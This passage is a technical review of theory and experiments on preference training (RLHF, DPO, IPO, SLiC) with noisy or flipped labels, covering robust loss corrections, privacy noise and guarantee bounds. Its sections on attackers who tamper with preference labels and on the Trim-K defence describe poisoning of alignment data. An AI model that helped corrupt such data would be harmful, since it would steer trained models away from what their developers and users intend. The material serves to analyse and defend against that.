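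More data would not remove the misfit of a score-based model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the expected suboptimality gap into a part due to misspecification and parts due to estimation error. The estimation error shrinks as the dataset grows, and the paper's method reduces it further, but the misspecification part stays the same.

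### What happens when the model is too simple

Simpler models can do much worse, even at ranking the pairs they trained on. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this for boosting, a technique that combines simple rules by a weighted vote. Their example also applies to a reward model that adds up two weighted features, say accuracy and warmth. For each of the four training pairs, the table shows how far the preferred response exceeds the rejected one on each feature.

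| Pair | Accuracy | Warmth | Margin after training with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | +0.05 | +0.25 | 0.73 |

The more accurate response wins in all four pairs, so a model that scores only accuracy ranks them all correctly. Without flips, training finds weights that rank every pair correctly. With 20 percent of labels flipped and unlimited data, the logistic loss is lowest at a weight of about 1.64 on accuracy and 2.60 on warmth (by direct calculation). Those weights rank pairs 2 and 3 wrongly, which raises the pairwise error from zero to 50 percent.

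Flipped copies of pair 1 keep the accuracy weight low. To give pairs 2 and 3 a comfortable margin of 1 through accuracy alone, the model would need a weight of 20. Pair 1 would then have a margin of 20, and each flipped copy of it would add about 20 to the loss. Keeping the weight low avoids this loss but leaves the other three pairs with tiny margins. The model can improve pair 4 by raising the warmth weight, which helps that pair five times as much as it hurts pair 2 or pair 3.

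Long and Servedio show that for any flip rate between 0 and 50 percent, and any loss in a broad convex family, some dataset of this kind causes the same failure. The family includes the logistic loss, so the result covers ordinary logistic regression, as *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) points out. The family does not include IPO's squared loss, which rises again at large margins. Neither stopping training early nor capping the total size of the weights prevents the failure.

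A richer model that could set each margin separately would give every pair a margin of 1.39 and rank all four correctly. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute this kind of failure to the restriction to linear models rather than to the loss or the training algorithm. A large language model is far more flexible than a sum of two features, so we can't conclude from the example that real reward models will fail this way.

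### Is the right order enough?

Flips distort scores more readily than they change the order of responses, so the distortion is arguably harmless. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that it ranks responses the way the true reward does. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores in the right order lead to the same choice.

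The argument is weaker when the developer uses the scores to train a policy with a penalty, as in RLHF, or trains the policy by DPO. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward ranks every response correctly, the best policy under that reward and the penalty earns more true reward than the reference policy. The proof assumes that the reference policy can produce every response and that the responses are not all equally good. But the best policy under that reward and the penalty may still earn much less true reward than the policy that clean labels would give.

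For example, suppose A, B and C are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 1. With the original scores, the best policy produces A 76 percent of the time. With the scores fitted after 20 percent flips (the middle row of the earlier table), it produces A only 56 percent of the time and achieves 57 percent as much improvement in true reward. Both sets of scores rank the three responses correctly.

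Sun and colleagues also prove that a model will mostly agree with the true order if it agrees closely enough with noisy labels. Their theorem requires more than 85 percent agreement with the recorded labels. At ε = 0.2, even a perfect model can't exceed 80 percent, so much of the range of noise rates that researchers report for preference data falls outside the theorem. The guarantee is also loose. For a model that agrees with 99 percent of the labels, it ensures at best that 60 percent of pairs are in the right order.

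Label flips can also change the order when judges compare only some of the pairs. Suppose they compare W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z, but never W with X. The true gaps are 4 between W and Z and 1.9 for each of the other two pairs, so W is better than X by 0.2. After 20 percent flips, the gap of 4 becomes 1.32 and each gap of 1.9 becomes 0.95. The fitted scores put W 1.32 above Z and X 1.91 above Z, so the model prefers X to W. It fits all three sets of comparisons perfectly but still gets the fourth pair wrong. Adding a few direct comparisons of W and X would not fix this, because the many other comparisons would outweigh them.

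### From unlimited data to one label per pair

Real preference datasets fall far short of the unlimited data that these arguments assume. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, where 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots gave each one more than 26,000 matches on average. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison. With one label per pair, an incorrect label may be the only direct evidence about that pair.

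Flips also increase the amount of data a model needs. The number of labels needed to tell which response most judges prefer grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between P′ and one half, and flips multiply that distance by 1 − 2ε. Compared with training on labels with no flips, a developer therefore needs about 2.8 times as many labels at 20 percent noise, 25 times as many at 40 percent, and 100 times as many at 45 percent. A dataset that is large enough at low noise rates can be far too small near 50 percent, which is another possible reason for the late collapse in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

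In practice, a reward model has to make up for missing labels by learning from similar pairs. How well it does this depends on the network and how long it trains, and the flip formula includes neither. A large network may instead memorise the flipped labels and never learn P′. The formula also assumes errors are spread evenly. If they cluster on one kind of prompt and exceed 50 percent there, the majority label on those prompts is wrong, and more data only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

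## What has been proved for linear models and noise-corrected losses?

Ordinary training on flipped labels produces score gaps that are too small, even with unlimited data. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct this by changing the loss. If the model's scores are also a weighted sum of fixed features, theorists can prove a limit on how much worse the trained policy is than the best one, for a given number of comparisons. Developers would most like a guarantee about the policy itself, but these proofs rely on assumptions that real language models don't meet.

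### Undoing the flips in the loss

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out how to train a classifier on randomly flipped labels as if they were clean. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the same idea to preferences. Their method, robust DPO, computes the loss of each comparison twice, once with the recorded label and once with the label reversed, and minimises

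[(1 − ε) · loss(recorded) − ε · loss(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.3, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.75 and the reversed label a weight of −0.75. Let G be the loss under the clean label and H the loss under its reverse. With probability 0.7 the recorded label is clean, and the formula gives 1.75G − 0.75H. With probability 0.3 it is flipped, and the formula gives 1.75H − 0.75G. On average, G has a weight of 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, and H has a weight of 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0. The corrected loss therefore equals the clean loss on average, which statisticians call being unbiased. The algebra works for any ε below 0.5 and any loss, so the correction also applies to reward models, IPO and SLiC.

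For the logistic loss, reversing a label adds exactly the reward margin z to the loss. The robust DPO loss is therefore the ordinary DPO loss minus z · ε/(1 − 2ε), or minus 0.75z at ε = 0.3. This extra term pushes the margin of every comparison towards its label with the same strength. That is the wrong direction for flipped labels, but they are in the minority, and on average the push restores the margin that the flips removed.

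Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses the same two losses with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Because both weights are positive, the loss equals the DPO loss plus 0.3z, and minimising the extra term pushes z against the label. The idea comes from label smoothing, a standard guard against overfitting. A third option, which we can call the noisy likelihood, includes the flips in the predicted probability and minimises −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

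The table compares the four losses at ε = 0.3. The middle columns show how strongly a comparison pushes the model towards its recorded label at different margins. The last column shows the score gap that a model trained with each loss learns from unlimited data when 90 percent of judges prefer one response (a true gap of 2.20).

| Loss | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 | Gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
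| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.28 | 0.26 |
| Robust DPO | 1.63 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 2.20 |
| Noisy likelihood | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 2.20 |

Conservative DPO shrinks the gap more than ordinary DPO does, as a second round of label flips would, but it still ranks the responses correctly. It also stops widening a pair's margin at 0.85, which limits how far a network can fit any single wrong label.

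Robust DPO, by contrast, keeps pushing the margin wider however well the model already fits the label, and the strength of that push never falls below 0.75. If each pair has one label and the network is flexible enough to set every margin separately, it can lower the loss indefinitely by widening its margins in favour of the recorded labels, including the flipped ones. The correction doesn't prevent this because it is right only on average over many labels, and each pair has just one.

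IPO avoids this problem because its squared loss has a target margin. Algebraically, the correction only raises the target from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − 2ε), or 1.25 at ε = 0.3. Multiplying β by 0.4 in ordinary IPO would give the same result.

The noisy likelihood has its minimum in the right place, as the last column shows, although Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average differs from the clean loss. Weng, He and Zhou (2025) later proved in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that a method based on this likelihood learns at a near-optimal rate, so the unbiased correction is not the only way to get a good guarantee.

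### The guarantee for robust DPO

The main theorem of Chowdhury and colleagues covers log-linear policies. In such a policy, the logarithm of each response's probability is a weighted sum of d fixed features, minus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. One can picture a language model with every layer frozen except the last. If the n training comparisons vary along every direction of the feature space, then with high probability the suboptimality gap is at most of the order

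√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

κ measures coverage, γ measures how informative the labels are about the scores, and β is the penalty strength. The best policy means the best under the penalised objective.

The noise rate ε appears only in the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 at 20 percent noise, 2.5 at 30 percent, 5 at 40 percent and 10 at 45 percent. The factor grows slowly at first and then steeply, which fits experiments where performance declines slowly at first and collapses at high noise. The amount of extra data needed to offset the factor matches the earlier estimate from label counts.

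The proof starts with the gradient of the corrected loss at the true weights. This gradient has mean zero if the clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy belongs to the log-linear family, and every label has the same known flip rate. If any of these conditions fails, the gradient can have a nonzero mean, which more data would not remove. Because the labels are independent, the random part of the gradient shrinks like √(d/n).

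Next, the proof has to show that a small gradient means a small error in the weights, which requires the loss to curve upwards. Subtracting 0.75z does not change the curvature, because z is a linear function of the weights. The correction therefore multiplies the random part of the gradient by 1/(1 − 2ε) without increasing the curvature, which produces the noise factor.

Limits on the weights and features keep the curvature from vanishing. If margins could grow without limit, some preferences would be almost certain, and we could learn very little about the exact margin from their labels. γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest margin allowed. It is 0.105 for a maximum margin of 2, 0.018 for 4 and 0.0003 for 8. Raising the maximum from 2 to 4 makes the bound about six times as large, while flipping 40 percent of clean labels makes it five times as large.

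Coverage matters in the last step, which turns the error in the weights into a loss of reward. κ measures coverage by comparing how much the features vary under any policy in the family with how much they vary under the reference policy, which generated the training responses. Suppose one feature records whether an answer gives a drug dose, and the reference policy almost never gives one. The comparisons then provide little information about that feature's weight, yet a trained policy could give doses all the time. If the feature's variance can grow a hundredfold, κ is at least 100 and the bound is at least ten times as large as with perfect coverage.

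Without the condition on the feature directions, the theorem adds a term of order √κ · (d/n)^(1/4). Halving that term takes 16 times as many comparisons. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) removed the term in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* with a better analysis of the same algorithm.

Chowdhury and colleagues also give a version of their error bound for neural networks, whose features change during training. This version has an extra term that depends on how sharply the network's outputs can curve as its weights change. The term grows with the noise rate and doesn't shrink with more data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network's policy approaches the best one as data increases.

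### What if the noise rate is wrong?

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, where they could set the noise level. They trained GPT2-large to continue review openings in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. They flipped 40 percent of the 10,000 training labels and trained each policy for 1,000 steps.

| Training method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
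| DPO, no flips | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The correction also helped when the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, raising the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94. These are good results for networks that the log-linear theorem does not cover. But the researchers knew the flip rate, and they trained for only 1,000 steps of 16 comparisons, about 1.6 passes through the data, which left little time for the margins to grow very large.

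The true noise rate in Anthropic's dialogue data was unknown, so the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on test comparisons. With Llama-2-7B as the policy, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51 percent, against 46 percent for DPO and 39 percent for conservative DPO. The tuned value of 0.1 is half the lower end of the 20 to 40 percent range that Gao and colleagues collected, and it is not an estimate of the noise.

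Overestimating the rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose again that 90 percent of judges prefer one response. If the true rate is 0.3 and the developer assumes 0.1, robust DPO learns a gap of 0.85 instead of 2.20, which is too small but still better than the 0.66 from ordinary DPO. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.3, the recorded labels favour the better response 82 percent of the time, and the correction converts this to a preference of 130 percent. No finite gap can match this, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. This happens whenever the assumed rate is higher than the share of recorded labels that go against the majority. On pairs where nearly all judges agree, even a slight overestimate is enough to cause it.

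Robust DPO may also help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT2-large on 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial decisions. They got better results by flipping about 27 percent of the clean labels and applying robust DPO than by applying ordinary DPO to the clean labels. The dataset is small, and they suggest the added noise may reduce overoptimisation. But if robust DPO with added noise can outperform ordinary DPO on clean labels, a higher win rate on real data doesn't show that robust DPO has corrected for labelling errors.

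### Privacy noise and deliberate tampering

The developer knows the exact flip rate, ε, when noise is added deliberately to protect privacy. For example, someone's answer to "which of these financial plans would you choose?" can reveal private information. Under randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, each person's device flips the answer with a fixed probability before sending it, so no single recorded answer proves what the person chose.

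Zhou and colleagues combine this privacy noise with an attacker who inspects the dataset and can then change up to a share α of its labels. They find that the attacker does more harm by changing labels after the privacy flips than before them.

For example, suppose 80 percent of 1,000 people prefer response A, the privacy mechanism flips 30 percent of answers, and an attacker changes 50 votes from A to B. If the attacker goes first, A's share falls to 75 percent, and the flips bring it to 60 percent. Undoing the flips gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.40 = 75 percent, an error of 5 points. If the flips come first, A's share is 62 percent, and the attacker lowers it to 57 percent. Undoing the flips gives 67.5 percent, an error of 12.5 points. The correction multiplies every difference by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 here, but when the attacker goes first, the flips have already shrunk the attacker's change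 by the same factor.

Tampering also differs from random flips in that more data doesn't remove its effect. The bound on the suboptimality gap has one term that shrinks as the dataset size n grows and a second that stays the same. The next table shows how the second term depends on α and ε, leaving out the factors for coverage and curvature. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in the third row.

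| Result | Policies | Tampering before flips | Tampering after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified analysis | Log-linear | √α | √α/(1 − 2ε) |
| Unified analysis, RLHF with every feature direction covered | Linear reward | α | α/(1 − 2ε) |
| SquareχPO | Any finite family | √α | √(α/(1 − 2ε)) |
| Weng and colleagues | Any finite family | α | α/(1 − 2ε) |

If an attacker controls 1 percent of the labels, √α is 0.1, ten times larger than α. But the results in the last two rows assume a weaker attacker. Each label independently has a probability α of coming from a bad source, so the attacker can't look through the finished dataset and choose which labels to corrupt.

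SquareχPO uses the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is never more than 1, whereas a single wrong label can add an unlimited amount to the logistic loss. Weng and colleagues improved the bound for SquareχPO with a more careful analysis, and proved similar bounds for a policy that collects new comparisons during training. They could not extend their results for the noisy likelihood, a logarithmic loss, to tampered labels. That problem remains open, although developers mostly train with logarithmic losses.

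### Coverage of one policy or of all of them

The theorem for robust DPO requires good coverage of every policy in the family, including policies nobody would want to deploy. Zhou and colleagues show where this requirement comes from. Under their linear assumptions, RLHF and DPO both reduce to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The bounds for both methods worsen in the same way when the logistic function is flat, and differ mainly in the coverage they require.

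For RLHF, Zhou and colleagues add a precaution called pessimism. The algorithm finds all the reward weights that are reasonably consistent with the comparisons, scores each policy under the weights least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the best score. A policy that relies on kinds of responses judges rarely compared gets a low score, since some plausible weights rate those responses badly. The bound then requires good coverage only of the policy the developer hopes to match. DPO has no such step, so its bound depends on the worst-covered policy in the family, and they cite an earlier proof that standard DPO can't avoid this dependence. Ordinary RLHF doesn't search for the least favourable weights either, so the better guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it.

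SquareχPO builds pessimism into a DPO-style loss, following an earlier method called χPO. If a response is u times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy, its implicit reward is β log u in DPO and β(u + log u) in χPO. With β = 0.1, making a response 20 times as likely raises its implicit reward by 0.3 in DPO and by 2.2 in χPO. A χPO policy can therefore fit the same large reward margin as a DPO policy while staying much closer to the responses that judges compared.

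### Removing the comparisons an attacker would choose

An attacker who picks which labels to flip can steer training towards a particular policy. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a defence that doesn't try to identify the flipped labels and needs only an upper limit K on the number of flips.

Their defence uses a special property of log-linear policies. If v is the difference between the features of the two responses, the gradient of the DPO loss is −βσ(−z)v with the original label and βσ(z)v with the label reversed. Since σ(z) and σ(−z) sum to 1, a flip changes the gradient by βv at every point in training. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage flipping each pair could do, even if someone has already flipped it.

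The method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs that could do the most damage and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps every pair but gives these pairs less weight. The drawback of both is that these pairs are the ones whose responses differ most, and they may be among the most informative comparisons. Gao and colleagues' filter dropped pairs with close scores, which is nearly the opposite approach.

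Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient, and hence the trained policy, can end up from what clean data would give. The limit holds for every choice of K flips, but its closed form is weak. Suppose that K = 500 out of 10,000 comparisons, that a flip among the 500 most exposed pairs shifts that pair's gradient by 0.15 on average, and that the value for the next most exposed pair is 0.08. The worst attack on ordinary DPO then moves the average gradient by at most 0.0075. Trimming those 500 pairs lowers this limit to 0.0042, but the closed form adds 0.0115 for the harm done by removing good data. The total is always larger than the limit without trimming. Trimming therefore helps only if the removed pairs are similar enough to the rest that losing them matters much less than the formula allows. The experiments are consistent with this, as hard trimming helps most when the attack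 concentrates on exposed pairs. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem does not rank the methods.

The guarantees apply only to log-linear policies, though Yang and colleagues report preliminary experiments with small nonlinear ones. In a neural network, the features change during training, so the damage from a flipped label changes too, and nobody can calculate it fully in advance. The proof also assumes that the policy stays within a limited distance of the reference policy during training.

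### What no method can avoid

All of these theorems give upper bounds on how much worse the policy is than the best one. A large upper bound may only mean that the proof is crude. Showing that noise must do harm requires a lower bound that holds for every possible method.

A small example shows why tampering makes some loss unavoidable. Suppose a developer wants to know whether 52 percent or 48 percent of judges prefer response A. An attacker who can change 2 percent of the labels can turn either case into an even split, and then no method can tell the two apart, however many labels there are. If privacy flips at ε = 0.3 come first, the shares become 50.8 and 49.2 percent, and the attacker needs to change only 0.8 percent of the labels, which is smaller by the same factor of 2.5 as before. Tampering after the flips is therefore harder to defend against because the labels contain less information,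 which a better algorithm can't change.

For random flips, earlier work on private preference data proved that the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is unavoidable. Even a developer who knows the exact flip rate and uses the best possible loss needs more data than with clean labels. This is a worst-case result, meaning that every method does this badly on some problem, but a particular language model and dataset may be easier.

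Weng and colleagues derive their lower bounds for tampering from simpler problems, such as estimating an average or choosing between options whose rewards the learner can see. Learning from comparisons is at least as hard, since a comparison gives less information than a reward. These bounds match the upper ones in their dependence on n, α and ε, but they omit the factors for coverage and the range of rewards. Those factors can be very large; in Weng and colleagues' upper bound, a reward range of 4 alone contributes e⁸, or about 3,000. It remains unclear how much of this is unavoidable and how much comes from the proofs. Zhou and colleagues likewise present some of their claims about the best possible dependence on coverage as conjectures.

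### How large the bounds are for a language model

The theorem for robust DPO has an unspecified constant, but setting it to 1 gives a rough idea of the bound's size. Suitable example values are a last layer with 4,096 features, which is common for models with about 7 billion parameters, a β of 0.1 and a largest margin of 4. With perfect coverage and no flipped labels, the bound falls below the trivial limit, the maximum possible reward, only after about 660 million comparisons. With 30 percent of labels flipped, it takes about 4 billion, while the Anthropic-Helpful dataset has 161,000. The theorem shows how the error scales with the noise and the amount of data, but it does not predict the error of an actual model.

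The results for general families of policies do not assume fixed features, but they replace d with the logarithm of the number of policies in the family. If every possible setting of a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters counts as a policy, this logarithm is about 78 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any public dataset. More refined ways of counting may give smaller numbers. The theorems also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

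Most developers use the ordinary DPO loss and don't know the flip rate ε in their data. The guarantees for robust DPO apply to ordinary DPO only when ε is zero. When labels are flipped, the gradient of the ordinary loss no longer averages to zero at the true weights, so the first step of the proof fails.

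## What has been proved for ordinary preference training stopped early?

In October 2025, Im and Li released a theorem that covers the ordinary DPO loss on flipped labels, provided that training stops early. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2026. Im and Li claim the first generalisation guarantee for preference optimisation under noisy feedback. This claim needs some qualification because Chowdhury and colleagues' 2024 guarantee for robust DPO already covers random flips, though it needs a corrected loss and bounds the suboptimality gap. Im and Li's theorem bounds the pairwise error and works for uncorrected losses, including DPO, IPO and SLiC.

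### Two clusters and two tokens

A language model turns a prompt into a list of d numbers, called an embedding. Its output layer then turns the embedding into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The proof assumes that the embeddings stay fixed while the output layer is trained. It also treats gradient descent as a continuous motion rather than a series of steps.

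All embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere in d dimensions. Half of the prompts cluster around one centre and half around another. In the first cluster, the preferred response is a single token, say "yes", and the rejected one is "no". In the second cluster, the preference is reversed.

Two numbers describe how hard the clusters are to tell apart. The angle between the centres is 2φ, and the concentration k (γ in the paper) measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre. The clusters follow the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. In high dimensions, even a useful cluster can be very loose. At k = ½, a typical embedding is about 76 degrees from its own centre, but most of that distance is in directions unrelated to the other cluster.

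To justify assuming that embeddings lie on a sphere, Im and Li measured Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings of short statements about personality traits. The average length was 139.6, with a standard deviation below 1 percent of that, and the average cosine similarity between an embedding and its group's mean was 0.96. The embeddings therefore have similar lengths, and those in the same group point in similar directions. The distribution also requires the scatter around the mean to be equal in all directions, which these measurements don't establish.

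The restriction to two tokens matters because, in this model, training on one comparison affects another only if their responses share tokens. The change in the other comparison's margin is proportional to the similarity of the two embeddings times a number that measures how the responses overlap. That number is 2 if both comparisons have the same preferred and rejected tokens, −2 if the tokens are swapped, and 0 if they have no tokens in common. Training on a comparison of "yes" with "no" would therefore have no effect on a comparison of "three" with "four". Real preference data consist of long responses that differ from prompt to prompt, so training on one comparison would affect others far less.

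### Why early training compares two averages

Training starts from the reference policy, so every reward margin is zero and every comparison has the same influence on the first update. Let eᵢ be the embedding of prompt i, and let sᵢ be +1 if the recorded label favours "yes" and −1 if it favours "no". The first update moves the output layer in the direction

w = (1/n) · Σ sᵢeᵢ.

If the two labels are equally common, w is half the difference between the average of the embeddings labelled "yes" and the average of those labelled "no". The model then favours "yes" for any new prompt on the "yes" side of the boundary, which is the plane through the sphere's centre at right angles to w.

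The choice of loss affects only the speed of this first update. The slope at zero margin is −½ for DPO and −1 for IPO and SLiC, so all three start in the same direction. One theorem can therefore cover all three, but for the same reason a developer can't use it to determine which is most robust to noise.

If each cluster has 500 prompts and 30 percent of the labels are flipped at random, the prompts labelled "yes" include about 350 from the first cluster and 150 from the second, and the numbers are reversed for those labelled "no". The average of the "yes" group is 0.7 times the first cluster's average plus 0.3 times the second's. Subtracting the average of the "no" group leaves 0.4 times the original difference. In general, flipping a fraction ε of the labels at random multiplies the difference by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction.

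Label noise scales the signal by 1 − 2ε, but an average of n random embeddings still misses its target by roughly 1/√n. The ratio of signal to sampling error is therefore proportional to (1 − 2ε)√n. Matching the ratio for clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 6.25 times as many at ε = 0.3. The factor is the same as for repeated labels on a single pair, but here each prompt needs only one label because all the prompts in a cluster contribute to the same average.

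The next table applies this to one of the paper's simulation settings, with 512 dimensions, k = ½ and centres 120 degrees apart. The last two columns are rough calculations of the pairwise error for a model that uses only the difference between the two averages.

| Noise rate ε | Signal left | Clean comparisons worth as much as 2,000 noisy ones | Error, n = 200 | Error, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
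| 0% | 100% | 2,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 40% | 320 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 20% | 80 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 10% | 20 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 47.5% | 5% | 5 | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

With 2,000 comparisons, 45 percent noise barely lowers the model's accuracy, because the problem is so easy that about 20 clean comparisons would nearly solve it. The extra comparisons make up for the noise. On a harder problem that needed 2,000 comparisons even without noise, accuracy would start to fall at much lower noise rates.

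### The theorem

As training continues, the margins become unequal, so some comparisons affect the boundary more than others and it can turn away from its initial direction. Im and Li limit this turn by limiting the training time. Under the hinge loss used in SLiC, the boundary doesn't turn until some margin reaches 1, because the slope of the loss is constant up to that point. Im and Li complete the proof by showing that nearly all new embeddings fall close enough to their own centre to be on the correct side of the boundary.

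The full statement is in the paper's appendix. Let ρ be a small allowance for how far the boundary turns, and let D be the maximum curvature of the loss at positive margins, which is ¼ for DPO and 2 for IPO. The theorem assumes that

- there are at least 25 comparisons and 64 dimensions;
- tan φ ≤ √(log n);
- M = k/(5(k + 2)) − cos φ − 2√ρ is positive;
- training lasts no longer than sin ρ/(4β²D), divided by the learning rate.

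Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/n − 8/(n²d²), the pairwise error is at most

c · exp(−dk²/(5(2 + k)))

for some constant c, at every noise rate up to

½ − (16/M² + 3/2) · ((2 + k)/k) · √(log n / n).

The noise rate ε does not appear in the error bound. If the threshold for some dataset is 40 percent, the theorem gives the same guarantee at 5 percent noise as at 39 percent, and none at 41 percent. It identifies a range of noise rates in which the error stays tiny, but a developer couldn't use it to work out how much worse 30 percent noise is than 10 percent.

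Im and Li prove a similar result for uncertain judges, whose errors follow a Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable temperature. They convert the temperature into an equivalent noise rate and lower the threshold by a term of order 1/d. These errors are concentrated near the boundary between the clusters, so the correctly labelled prompts tend to be the clearer ones, and the argument for random flips still applies.

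### How many comparisons the conditions require

The conditions are much harder to meet than the paper's informal summary suggests. However tight the clusters are, k/(5(k + 2)) is always below 1/5, so M can be positive only if cos φ is below 1/5. The centres must then be at least 157 degrees apart, and tan φ must be greater than √24. But tan φ can't exceed √(log n), so log n must be greater than 24. The theorem as printed therefore applies only to datasets with more than e²⁴ (about 26 billion) comparisons.

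Even that does not raise the noise threshold above zero. With perfectly tight clusters, the best possible angle and a vanishing allowance for turning, the threshold becomes positive at about a trillion comparisons. With fewer comparisons, the theorem does not cover even clean labels. Above a trillion, the threshold rises quickly, reaching 49.7 percent at 10¹⁵ comparisons.

Looser clusters need far more. The table uses the five concentrations from the simulations, with 512 dimensions, and sets the unspecified constant c to 1.

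| Concentration k | Average cosine with own centre | Error bound | Comparisons required by the angle conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.06 | 47% | over 10³¹³⁷ |
| 1/4 | 0.12 | 6% | over 10⁸⁷⁹ |
| 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.004% | over 10²⁷¹ |
| 1 | 0.41 | 2 × 10⁻¹³% | over 10⁹⁷ |
| 2 | 0.62 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³% | over 10⁴³ |

These numbers reflect the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem. The proof uses the fact that an embedding less than φ degrees from its own centre must be on the correct side of an ideal boundary, and it treats every embedding further out as a possible error. At k = ½ and φ = 60 degrees, almost all embeddings are further out, typically about 76 degrees from their centre. But nearly all of their scatter is parallel to the boundary, and the rough calculation above puts the actual error below one in a thousand.

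The upper limit on tan φ also seems to be a technical matter, because it excludes clusters at exactly opposite points of the sphere, which should be the easiest to separate. The error bound is also smaller than anyone needs. The same steps with an exponent one tenth as large would allow cos φ to be as high as 0.56, which in the most favourable case would cut the requirement from a trillion comparisons to under two million. A developer with tight, well-separated clusters might then be able to use the result, although at k = ½ the requirement would still be impractically large.

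One step of the proof seems to use too small a bound. It assumes that the average sideways scatter of a cluster's sample is at most 4/n, but an average of n/2 independent vectors should typically have a length of up to about √(2/n). For 2,000 comparisons, that is 0.032 instead of 0.002. The proof already allows for larger errors, of order √(log n / n), so a correction would probably change the constants but not the general form of the result.

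### How short the training has to be

The time limit is also strict. M can be positive only if ρ is less than 0.01. Under DPO, this keeps every reward margin below about 0.01, so the training loss, which starts at 0.693, cannot fall below about 0.688.

A model at this stage can still have a pairwise error close to zero, even though its policy has hardly changed. For example, if "yes" is the correct response to a prompt and the reference policy was equally likely to produce either token, then with β = 0.1, a margin of 0.01 raises the probability of "yes" from 50 to only 52.5 percent. Nobody would stop training there in practice. Im and Li argue that analysing a limited number of steps is closer to real fine-tuning than assuming that training converges. That is reasonable, but the theorem covers only the very beginning of training, and real fine-tuning falls somewhere between that and convergence.

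### What symmetry proves at 50 percent noise

A separate part of the theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any pair of clusters, and concerns the average error over all the noisy datasets one might draw. In a dataset of ten prompts, for example, flipping only the labels of prompts 1, 4 and 7 is exactly as likely at noise rate ε as flipping only the other seven is at 1 − ε.

The two patterns produce opposite labels on every prompt. Because training starts with all margins at zero and the embeddings are fixed, opposite labels push the output layer in exactly opposite directions. The resulting models disagree on every new pair, so if one has an error of 8 percent, the other's is 92 percent. The average error at noise rate 1 − ε is therefore 1 minus the average error at ε.

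The average error at ε = 0.5 is therefore exactly one half. The curve of error against noise also has a second derivative of zero there, which Im and Li describe as an inflection point, so the error approaches one half roughly in a straight line.

The symmetry does not determine the rest of the curve. A model that memorised one noisy label for each prompt, and was tested on the same prompts, would have an error equal to ε at every noise rate, and this straight line satisfies the symmetry. So does the curve in the last column of the earlier table, where the error stays near zero until 45 percent noise and then rises sharply. The late collapse that Gao and colleagues found looks more like the second curve, but the symmetry gives no reason to expect it over the first. The amount of surplus data determines which curve occurs.

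### Simulations with artificial clusters

Im and Li first tested their predictions on artificial embeddings in 512 dimensions. They trained a linear model with two outputs for ten passes through the data, using each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, and measured its accuracy on 2,000 new samples. They raised the noise rate from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 2.5 points and averaged 100 runs for each setting. In one set of tests they varied k from 1/8 to 2 with 2,000 training samples, and in another they varied the number of training samples from 200 to 2,000 with k = ½.

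Accuracy fell slowly at low noise rates and faster near 50 percent. Tighter clusters and larger datasets delayed the fall, and the tightest clusters lost almost no accuracy over most of the range. All the curves were nearly straight as they approached 50 percent noise. The three losses behaved alike, as they should if early training mostly compares averages.

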